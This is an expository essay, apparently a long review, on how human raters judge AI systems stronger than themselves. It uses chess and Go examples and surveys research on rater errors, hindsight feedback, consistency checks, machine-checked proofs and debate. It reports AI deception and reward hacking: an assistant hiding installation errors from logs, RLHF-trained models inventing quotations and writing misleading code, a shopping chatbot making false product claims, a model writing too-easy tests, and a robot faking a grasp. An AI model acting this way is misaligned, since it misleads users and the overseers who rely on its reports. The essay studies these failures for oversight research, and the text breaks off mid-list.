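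The scores also have problems. Only four players took part, each given different concepts and at most 16 puzzles per round. No comparison group practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They present the results as a proof of concept, which seems right. Even so, four of the best players in the world missed about half of the new puzzles after their lesson, so seeing the ideas a few times was not enough to master them.

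Engines give scores without explanations, which makes learning from them slow. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) observes that even elite grandmasters spend hours turning engine play into plans a person can use. The paper tested whether language models could write the explanations. Without chess tools, GPT-5.4, since superseded, made errors in 22.0% of the claims that software could check. Access to an engine and other tools cut this to 9.2%.

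### The best move for someone who must play on

An engine scores a move on the assumption that near-perfect play follows. A person has to find the later moves without help, so the move with the highest score may be a bad choice. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how hard the engine's recommended line is to follow. At each turn, the measure compares the best move with the second best. If the gap between them is Δ centipawns, the chance of picking the best is

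p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ₀ is the smallest difference that a player can reliably notice, which Barthelemy sets at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Multiplying these chances over a line of eight half-moves (four by each side) gives the probability of finding the whole line. The entropy of the line is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which runs from 0, when every move is obvious, to 8, when each move has a one-in-two chance of being found. Suppose the best move is 30 centipawns better than the second-best at every turn.

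| Player | Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding all eight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Intermediate | 65% | 3% | 5.0 |
| Beginner | 57% | 1% | 6.4 |

Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, treating an entropy above 4 as too much for most people. For beginners and intermediate players, the engine's line usually exceeded that limit, even in positions where one side had a large advantage. For experts, the difficult positions were mainly those within 100 centipawns of equality, which made up about 64% of the total. Barthelemy concludes that engine scores often have little practical value for ordinary players.

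The conclusion is reasonable, but entropy is not a good measure of danger. It is highest when the two best moves are equally good, and choosing the "wrong" one then does not weaken the player's position. A player who never chooses the engine's top move may still be playing almost perfectly. The results also come from applying a formula with assumed values of Δ₀ to positions from elite games, and no beginners or intermediate players took part.

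A better way to choose a practical move is to consider both how likely the player is to find the follow-up and how much missing it would reduce their chance of winning. Suppose a sharp move wins 80% of the time if the player then finds four difficult moves, and 20% of the time otherwise. A simple alternative wins 60% of the time regardless. An expert who finds each difficult move 95% of the time will find all four about 81% of the time, so the sharp move wins about 69% of games. An intermediate player who finds each one 65% of the time will find all four about 18% of the time, so the sharp move wins about 31%. The sharp move is better only for players who find each difficult move more than about 90% of the time.

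The engine would assign the intermediate player 20 percentage points of regret for choosing the simple move, even though that move nearly doubles the player's chances. Its score assumes the wrong player will make the follow-up moves, as does the judgment of a rater with the wrong agent in mind. Engine scores are therefore often the wrong way to measure the person's regret, though they suit an AI system that would have found all four moves.

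Even regret calculated from perfect information misses some differences between moves. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves may both lead to a draw with best play, although one sets the opponent much harder problems. A tablebase gives both a regret of zero, but the move that sets harder problems is clearly better against a human opponent.

### Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

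Superhuman programs can also be wrong in ways that people can see. Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used as their benchmark. The attacking program won most of its games against versions of KataGo far stronger than human players, even though amateurs could beat the attacker at ordinary Go. In its best-known strategy, the attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps scoring the stones as safe until it is too late to save them. People can understand and learn this strategy, and a strong amateur used it to beat leading programs without a computer's help during the games.

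KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Researchers also tried training new attackers and defenders in repeated, alternating rounds, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defenses worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat the defended programs.

In the ring position, engine-measured regret is backwards. Rescuing the stones looks like a wasted move because KataGo already scores them as safe, but it may be the only move that doesn't lose the game. A club player who knows the trick would judge that position better than the engine. Such positions are rare in professional games, so they probably had little effect on the averages that Shin and colleagues report. They matter much more when someone deliberately looks for the engine's mistakes, because an opponent who knows about a blind spot can steer every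 game toward it.

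## When raters misread what the system did

The club player who rejects the sacrifice sees the move correctly but misjudges its worth. Raters can also be wrong about what the system did. In 2017, OpenAI described a robot trained on human comparisons to grasp objects. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters surely knew that a real grasp was better than a fake one, but they rewarded the fake one because they mistook it for real.

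To cover such cases, the formula for perceived regret needs two more estimates. A rater who believes that the system took action â in state ŝ judges

V̂(ŝ) − Q̂(ŝ, â)

Errors in V̂ and Q̂ are about worth, while errors in ŝ and â are about what happened.

We cannot tell from a choice which kind of error led to it. Suppose a grandmaster rates the sacrifice and the solid move from a blurred video, mistakes the sacrifice for a different move, and correctly judges that this other move would win 50% of the time. With the same scale factor of 10 as before, the grandmaster chooses exactly as the club player does.

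| Rater | Estimate for the solid move | Estimate for the move they think they saw | Chance of preferring the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club player, clear view | 0.60 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Grandmaster, blurred video | 0.65 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Grandmaster, clear view | 0.65 | 0.80 | 82% |

The remedies differ, however. A written record of the moves would correct the grandmaster's choice, because the grandmaster already understands the attack. The club player would still need a lesson about it. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to judge depth. Hiring better judges of grasping would not have fixed the problem.

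The two errors are sometimes hard to tell apart. Someone who reads every line of a program but overlooks a security hole has seen the behavior in one sense and missed it in another. A practical test is whether a clear and complete record would change the rater's verdict without further explanation. It would for the grandmaster, but the program's reader already has the complete record, so that case is closer to the club player's.

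### Believed features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré describe behavior by the features a rater cares about. Each feature has a weight, and the weights express what the rater wants. The rater's feedback applies those weights to the features they believe are present. With two features,

true score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

score behind the feedback = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂

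Here f₁ and f₂ are the true features and b₁ and b₂ are the believed ones. A believed feature can be a probability, such as a 20% suspicion that something is wrong.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the evaluator misses a vulnerability in code. Suppose, in a similar case, that a rater gives a weight of 4 to a program that works and −6 to one with a vulnerability. The rater trusts tidy code completely and thinks messy code has a 20% chance of being vulnerable.

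| Program | Works | Vulnerable | Believed chance of vulnerability | True score | Score behind the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and safe | Yes | No | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Messy and safe | Yes | No | 20% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Tidy and vulnerable | Yes | Yes | 0% | −2 | 4 |
| Crashes | No | No | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the logistic formula, the rater has about a 98% chance of preferring the tidy, vulnerable program to the one that crashes. If they saw the true features, they would prefer the crashing program 88% of the time.

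Suppose a learner has access to the true features and models the rater as knowing them too. If every pair appears equally often in its data, its best fit gives a vulnerability a weight of about +0.6, as if the rater slightly preferred programs with security holes. This happens because the only vulnerable program looked good to the rater and one of the safe ones looked suspicious.

A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can do much better. The tidy, safe program beats the crashing one by 4, so working is worth 4. It beats the messy one by 1.2, and the only difference the rater perceives between those two is a 20% chance of a vulnerability, so a vulnerability that is definitely present lowers a program's value by 1.2 / 0.2 = 6. The learner can then calculate that the tidy, vulnerable program is worth 4 − 6 = −2, even though the rater liked it and never caught a vulnerability.

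Marklund and Van Roy's method did not require knowledge of the rater's beliefs about what would happen after a segment. But when the rater has a false belief about the segment itself, someone has to specify that belief for the learner.

### When the true goals can be recovered

The recovery depended on the messy program. Without it, the rater never suspects a vulnerability, so the weight on vulnerabilities never affects a choice. Weights of −6 and +100 both fit the data perfectly. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the data leave undetermined. Here, any amount can be added to the true score of every vulnerable program without changing the rater's choices.

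More generally, unlimited comparisons recover the true goals if any change of weights that preserves all the believed differences between behaviors also preserves all the true differences. Raters can be wrong about almost everything as long as their beliefs vary enough. But the method fails when a feature matters and raters never suspect it is present.

A developer will rarely know exactly which features a rater has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A richer belief model covers the true one if, whatever the rater's goals, some choice of the richer model's weights gives the same true scores and the same believed scores. For example, a richer model might divide vulnerabilities into two types and add a feature for the number of comments. If no program has more than one vulnerability and the richer model also represents the rater's suspicions correctly, a weight of −6 on each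 type and 0 on comments reproduces the simpler model.

If the richer model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own, any weights that explain the rater's choices will get the true scores right. This is because covering ensures that at least one correct set of weights exists, and the lack of ambiguity ensures that every other set that fits the choices gives the same true scores.

The two requirements conflict because each added feature makes it easier to cover the true model but also adds a weight that the comparisons must determine. If raters sometimes suspect the first type of vulnerability but never the second, the comparisons don't determine the weight on the second, a problem the two-feature model didn't have.

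Lang and Forré propose getting a rich enough model from a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model behind chatbots. Developers would adapt it so that its internal representations mimic what a human evaluator believes about the system's behavior, then fit the weights to those representations. To score the behavior correctly, they would apply the same weights to a representation of what actually happened.

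The paper did not test this idea, and the abstract of its journal version calls it preliminary. No published test appears to have followed. The adaptation looks like the hard part, because a model that learned only to predict verdicts could mistake the rater's approval of the vulnerable program for a preference for vulnerabilities, which is the confusion the method is supposed to remove.

### Raters who see only part of the behavior

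A common cause of false beliefs is that raters see only some of what the system does. An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), examines this with an example in which an assistant installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 10. A failure is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because then the user doesn't know to fix it. When the log shows nothing, the rater assigns probability p to the assistant having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried, which is worth 0.

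| What the assistant does | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 5 − 3p |
| Does not try | 0 | −6p |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the rater unless p, the rater's probability that an empty log means a hidden failure, is above 5/6 (about 83%). When p is at or below 5/6, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

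A rater's suspicion can also skew training. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message, but the assistant can print a long log that the user would rather not see. If the rater tends to take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the installation, training favors the long log.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if a rater's view is always the same for the same behavior, and RLHF leads to a policy that looks best without being best, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof rests on a simple identity:

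apparent score = true score + overestimation − underestimation

The policy RLHF favors has a higher apparent score than the truly best policy but a lower true score. It must therefore cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy does. This result also applies to DPO.

A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and how the computer responds would be right on average even without reading the log. The less raters can see, the more their judgments depend on the beliefs, discussed earlier, about what sort of agent they are watching.

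Lang and colleagues also tested whether knowing the rater's beliefs helps. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and a learner that knew the beliefs found it in three. It failed in the other case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the learner could infer only an average of the two values from the rater's comparisons. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

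Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the learner's model of the rater's beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred goals. How small depends on how much the beliefs vary. In the programming example, if the rater's real suspicion of messy code is 20% and the learner assumes 21%, the inferred weight on vulnerabilities changes from −6 to about −5.7. If the real suspicion were only 1%, the same error of one percentage point could change the weight to −3.

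*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) proves a more general result about systems that answer questions. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent will give the answers the evaluator's process would approve, even when those answers are false. A robustly capable agent is roughly one that keeps doing well on its training objective when circumstances change. A rater who always trusts tidy code makes learnable mistakes because the system can predict them, whereas it can't predict when a rater will occasionally press the wrong button.

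### Approval and correctness after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a system's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two small, long-superseded language models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

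The people who judged the results worked under time limits, but the training signals came from other sources. For question answering, the researchers trained one reward model on judgments from people without a time limit and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They used this reward as a stand-in for human judgment because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

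Wen and colleagues then sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 people who judged question answering could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
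|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on the newer programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

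Both kinds of error seem to have contributed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and a rater who accepts an invented quotation is wrong about what the passage contains. It also made subtly flawed arguments, which a rater can read in full and still misjudge. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

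### The dispute over the setup

The question-answering result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o classified roughly 87% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the system usually could not find the right answer. The reward models did not receive the stories, so the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded.

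Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original setup, accuracy fell slightly while the reward rose, as in the first study. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the system and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, the system learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full stories, but the fall in the original setup must have depended partly on something other than the shortened, hidden stories.

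A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That is a reasonable way to model a hurried rater. Their defense of shortened inputs is weaker, because a developer who noticed that a system could not see the text it was answering questions about would normally fix the problem.

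The critique is also limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their measurements of how often the system was right undermine the claim that approval rises without correctness in question answering, but they do not show whether the remaining mistakes had become harder to catch. A system that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong.

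The programming result is better supported. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The main reason for caution is that only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

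The critics also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this incentive has already led to misleading behavior in products trained on feedback from their own users, which they distinguish from the paid annotators' judgments in standard RLHF. They object that the 2024 experiments provide little evidence of how often the incentive has an effect in ordinary training. The experiments are better evidence about a narrower case, in which a system cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot detect a wrong one. That case may become more common as developers train systems on problems that few people, if any, can solve.

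Another experiment suggests that training can also change which kinds of misleading statement do the most harm. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant and related the harm to four features of its language. Before RLHF, unverified claims were about as harmful as paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, paltering became more harmful and vague "weasel words" less so, while the harm from empty rhetoric did not change significantly. A rater who checks for false statements will catch an unverified claim that turns out to be wrong, but will miss paltering because every sentence in it is true.

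## Changing what raters are shown or asked

A developer who keeps human raters can give them more information, teach them how to judge or ask them a different question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried all three in a paper last revised in April 2026. They used the delivery game in which Knox and colleagues had compared preference models. All participants first learned what coins, roadblocks, sheep and the destination were worth. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would then form preferences from those values in the way a chosen model assumes.

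### Displaying, teaching and rewording

In the display experiment, 43 people saw three numbers beside each segment: the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between them. The difference, labeled "opportunity cost" on the screen, is the segment's regret. Another 39 people saw each segment's partial return, and a control group of 42 saw no numbers. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers.

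In the training experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practiced on example pairs with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs from a different map. The regret group worked out the "biggest possible final score", meaning the points so far plus the most the van could still earn. They could ignore the value of the start because both segments in each pair began on the same square.

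The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favor regret and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favor partial return.

The table shows how often people's choices matched those that an error-free follower of each model would have made. Each cell compares the control group with the group the researchers steered toward that model.

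| Change | Agreement with regret | Agreement with partial return |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 55.9% → 75.8% | 48.6% → 75.3% |
| Training, same game | 68.8% → 75.4% | 53.7% → 75.5% |
| Training, then a new game | 72.9% → 72.6% | 60.0% → 86.3% |
| New question | 69.9% → 68.7% | 54.8% → 65.2% |
| New question, game with chance | 65.9% → 61.2% | – |

Displaying regret had the largest effect on agreement with the regret model. It also improved the learned reward functions, which led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control group. But about a quarter of raters' choices still contradicted the displayed regret values.

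The control group in this experiment agreed with regret much less than the later control groups. One likely reason is that its segments began on different squares, so raters had to allow for how good each start was. People in the original delivery study gave the start only about half its proper weight. The experiments also recruited people from different websites and worded the question differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

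The display cannot help in a superhuman task, because calculating regret requires the true reward function and the value of optimal play from every state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for this reason. A developer who had both would not need raters. An engine could give the club player regret estimates of zero for the sacrifice and 0.15 for the solid move, but the player would then only be repeating those estimates, including the engine's mistakes.

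Raters who are trained don't need to see those numbers while rating. In the same game, people taught about regret made choices that followed it more closely, and the reward functions learned from those choices improved. Part of the effect may have come from the wording of the question, since the researchers asked these raters directly which path had the biggest possible final score.

Training on partial return changed people's choices even more, but the resulting reward functions produced poor driving. As in the original delivery study, the partial return model needed more pairs in which one van reached the destination early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind helped considerably. So even raters who follow a model faithfully can't make up for what the model can't identify.

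The researchers then taught people in the delivery game and had them rate another game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and most of the values are different. Training on partial return carried over, but training on regret did not. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to work out the score (4.6 against 6.0), although they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8). The researchers attribute the failure to carry over to fatigue, and note that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. Surprisingly, the reward functions learned from the regret group's choices still improved, a result that is hard to interpret with ten people per group.

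Of these tests, this one matters most for superhuman tasks. A developer can teach raters to judge regret only where someone knows the best play, such as in chess endings that a tablebase covers, and then has to hope that they can apply it elsewhere. In this test, what raters learned did not carry over even to a small game where they could see the whole map and knew what everything was worth.

Rewording the question shifted people toward partial return but had no clear effect on regret. Dandekar and colleagues had likewise found only a small effect from priming raters about a driver's skill. The researchers also tried rewording the question in a version of the game where tunnels send the van to a random place, so a good decision can turn out badly. Asking about decision-making slightly lowered agreement with regret, though this could easily be chance. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start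 with?" was meant to get people to judge by where the van ended up, luck included, but it made their choices fit regret significantly better. Nobody seems to know yet which wording will get people to judge a decision separately from its result.

All of these results except those for the display come from groups of nine or ten people. The statistical tests treat each group's several hundred choices as independent, which probably makes the findings look firmer than they are. The researchers discarded data from 52 of the 109 people in the main training and rewording experiments, mostly because those people did not understand the game well enough.

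Even if this training worked perfectly and a club player learned to ask which move has the best possible result, the player would still estimate the sacrifice at 0.45 and the solid move at 0.60. The training brings people's choices closer to perceived regret but doesn't change their estimates, so the player would fit the regret model better while still wrongly choosing the solid move.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a more promising use of their method, asking for different kinds of judgment and combining them. In a lottery, for example, judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgments of regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A club player may be unable to judge whether the sacrifice was a good decision but can see who won the game.

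### Judging after the outcome

Suppose a strong player finishes one game after the sacrifice and another after the solid move, and the club player sees only the results. The sacrifice wins 80% of the time and the solid move 65%, so the sacrifice has the better result in 28% of pairs, the solid move in 13%, and the rest are ties. If the club player splits the ties evenly, they choose the sacrifice 57.5% of the time, compared with 18% when they had to predict the results.

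A single pair of games is weak evidence, but on average it now favors the sacrifice, which is the better move. After 100 games with each move, the sacrifice will have won more games about 99% of the time. Waiting for the outcome removes an error that club players share and introduces luck, which averages out over many games.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that give advice. It distinguishes foresight value, how well a person expects things to go after the conversation, from hindsight value, which depends on an outcome that the conversation cannot distort. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making people too optimistic. To remove that incentive, the researchers show the judge an outcome before asking for a rating. A language model can simulate the outcome, provided it does not see the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but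 the chatbot can't influence them by exaggerating.

The researchers trained small, now-superseded models as chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's details, while the shopper had to ask. A larger language model played both the shopper and the judge, so no human feedback went into the training. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
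|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one was much more likely to mislead them. In one example, that chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did. Once people learned whether their purchase met their needs, the difference between the chatbots was obvious.

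This is good evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome is easy to establish. A television's resolution can be looked up, but to simulate the outcome of the sacrifice, a program would have to play the attack as well as a strong player. A program only as good as the club player would show the sacrifice failing. Hiding the conversation from the simulator prevents manipulation but doesn't make the simulation accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need something more elaborate.

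Seeing an outcome also doesn't tell raters what the alternatives would have achieved. Someone who pays $900 for a suitable television may be happy with it without knowing that another suitable one cost $600. The study measures benefit as the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so this purchase scores 0.67 out of a possible 1, and its regret is 0.33. The buyer can't see that shortfall unless someone lists the other options. People in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing more in hindsight, so they never found out whether they had missed a good purchase. In chess, raters would need to see what the best move would have achieved, which again requires someone to know the best move.

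#### Delay

Real outcomes avoid the problems of simulation, but they take time. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when an email on a similar topic arrives. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

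Trust was the only one of five ratings to change significantly, and only barely (p = 0.045), so the change may be a fluke. An email on the same topic also doesn't mean the advice had led to anything. One participant said the repeated surveys made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them, so some of the fall in trust may have come from being asked twice. About 69% of the conversations the extension captured were about homework, where feedback usually comes within days or weeks. A research plan might take years to succeed or fail, and by then developers would have replaced the system that wrote it.

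#### Luck

People also give too much weight to a single result when they judge a decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a classic experiment with 692 people. Each read about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Either the man or his physician chose the operation, which then succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 to 3.

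| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision and its regret were the same each time, but even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision about 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Telling raters to ignore luck will therefore probably not be enough.

However, these participants already knew the odds, so they learned almost nothing new about the decision from the result. The club player doesn't know the odds, so a win is real evidence that the sacrifice was sound, though it would be a mistake to treat one win as proof. Developers can avoid this mistake by averaging over many games, but they can't do that with a decision someone makes only once.

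#### Results that a system can manipulate

Judging by results creates another problem if the system can influence how people measure them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a program and then the program itself. When they trained it on the combined reward for both steps, it learned to write correct tests that were too easy and let bad programs pass.

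Their alternative rewards each step separately. An overseer predicts how useful a step will be, and later results don't affect the reward for that step. With the same ratings, the model scored lower during training but wrote better programs. In another task, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with the result of letting a fixed model finish the job, and the system began to exploit the reward again. They take this as a warning about hindsight feedback. They think the method of Liang and colleagues addresses deception within a single step but leaves room for schemes that take several steps.

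This alternative limits the system to learning plans that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard or impossible to learn this way. The overseer's predictions play the same role as the club player's estimates, and training on them would lead a system to abandon the sacrifice.

The choice between foresight and hindsight depends largely on how easily a system can fake a good result. In chess, the rules decide who won, so judging by results is clearly better for a rater who can't follow the play. In software, a program can pass its tests and still contain a security hole, and a rater who sees only the test results will reward it.

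### Checking answers against each other

People can sometimes show that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer or waiting for a result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of answers that cannot all be correct. In chess, for example, rotating a position with no pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so an engine should give both versions the same score. A beginner can see that the two positions are equivalent, even if neither they nor a grandmaster could say what the score should be.

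The researchers ran four such checks on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine. Its scores range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| What should leave the score unchanged | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
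| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The check on recommended moves follows from the definition of regret. The best move has zero regret, so playing it should not change the position's value. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

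A failed check also gives a minimum size for the error. If two scores should be equal but differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. The check does not show which one, so it can't replace the rater's judgment about which move is better.

Large failures were rare, and letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But when the researchers used a program to look for inconsistent positions, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed some of the checks. The method also works outside games. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but changed its decision when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

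The main weakness is that a system can be consistently wrong. The club player would undervalue the sacrifice just as much on a rotated board or with the colors swapped, and so would pass both checks. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing such tests does not make a system trustworthy.

Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict future events. A forecaster who gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election must be wrong, and anyone can see this before the vote. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks.

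The relationship did not hold when the researchers tried to use it. They adjusted one forecaster's answers until the answers agreed with each other on particular checks, but this did not make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A developer who trains a system to pass consistency checks would probably lose much of the information the checks had provided.

### Proofs that a computer can check

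Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a simple program to confirm that every step follows from the ones before, so the rater doesn't have to find the proof or even understand it.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Human experts had not found the refutation, but the proof let them be sure it was correct without relying on their own sense of whether the argument looked right.

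Machine checking can also correct human judgments. In the same month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

People still have to make one judgment, which is whether the formal statement says what they meant. A checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far easier than judging a long proof, and it doesn't require knowing how to prove the statement.

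A pass or fail verdict still does not measure regret. Suppose the reward is 1 for proving a given statement and 0 otherwise. A valid proof then has no regret, but a failed attempt has a regret of 1 if a better system would certainly have found a proof, and 0 if the statement is false and no proof exists. The checker rejects the attempt in both cases because it examines only the attempt itself, and regret also depends on what else the system could have written.

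If people want more than a correct proof, passing the checker does not show how far a proof is from the best one. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the October result within days. The checker had accepted the original without indicating that a simpler one existed. Similarly, a proof that an algorithm runs within a certain time does not show whether a faster algorithm is possible.

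To show that, someone has to prove that no faster algorithm exists, which is often much harder. Computer scientists had often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis instead, arguing that if it held, certain algorithms were close to the best possible. The proofs of how well those algorithms work still hold, but the refutation removed the reason for thinking that the algorithms could hardly be improved.

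## Using AI assistance to judge stronger systems

A proof checker examines only the proof it receives, so it can't point to a better one, but another AI system might be able to. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

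Their simplest example is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, and a judge who hears only that can't tell whether somewhere better exists. The other debater says Bali, which the judge likes more. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge can rank any two destinations, the only safe first answer is the best destination, because an opponent can beat any other by naming a better one.

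When the club player scored the solid move alone, they didn't know about the sacrifice. In a debate, the opponent would have a reason to mention it, but convincing the player that the sacrifice is better would be harder.

### What the argument assumes

For debate to work, four things have to be true of a bad answer:

1. The opponent can find the flaw in it.
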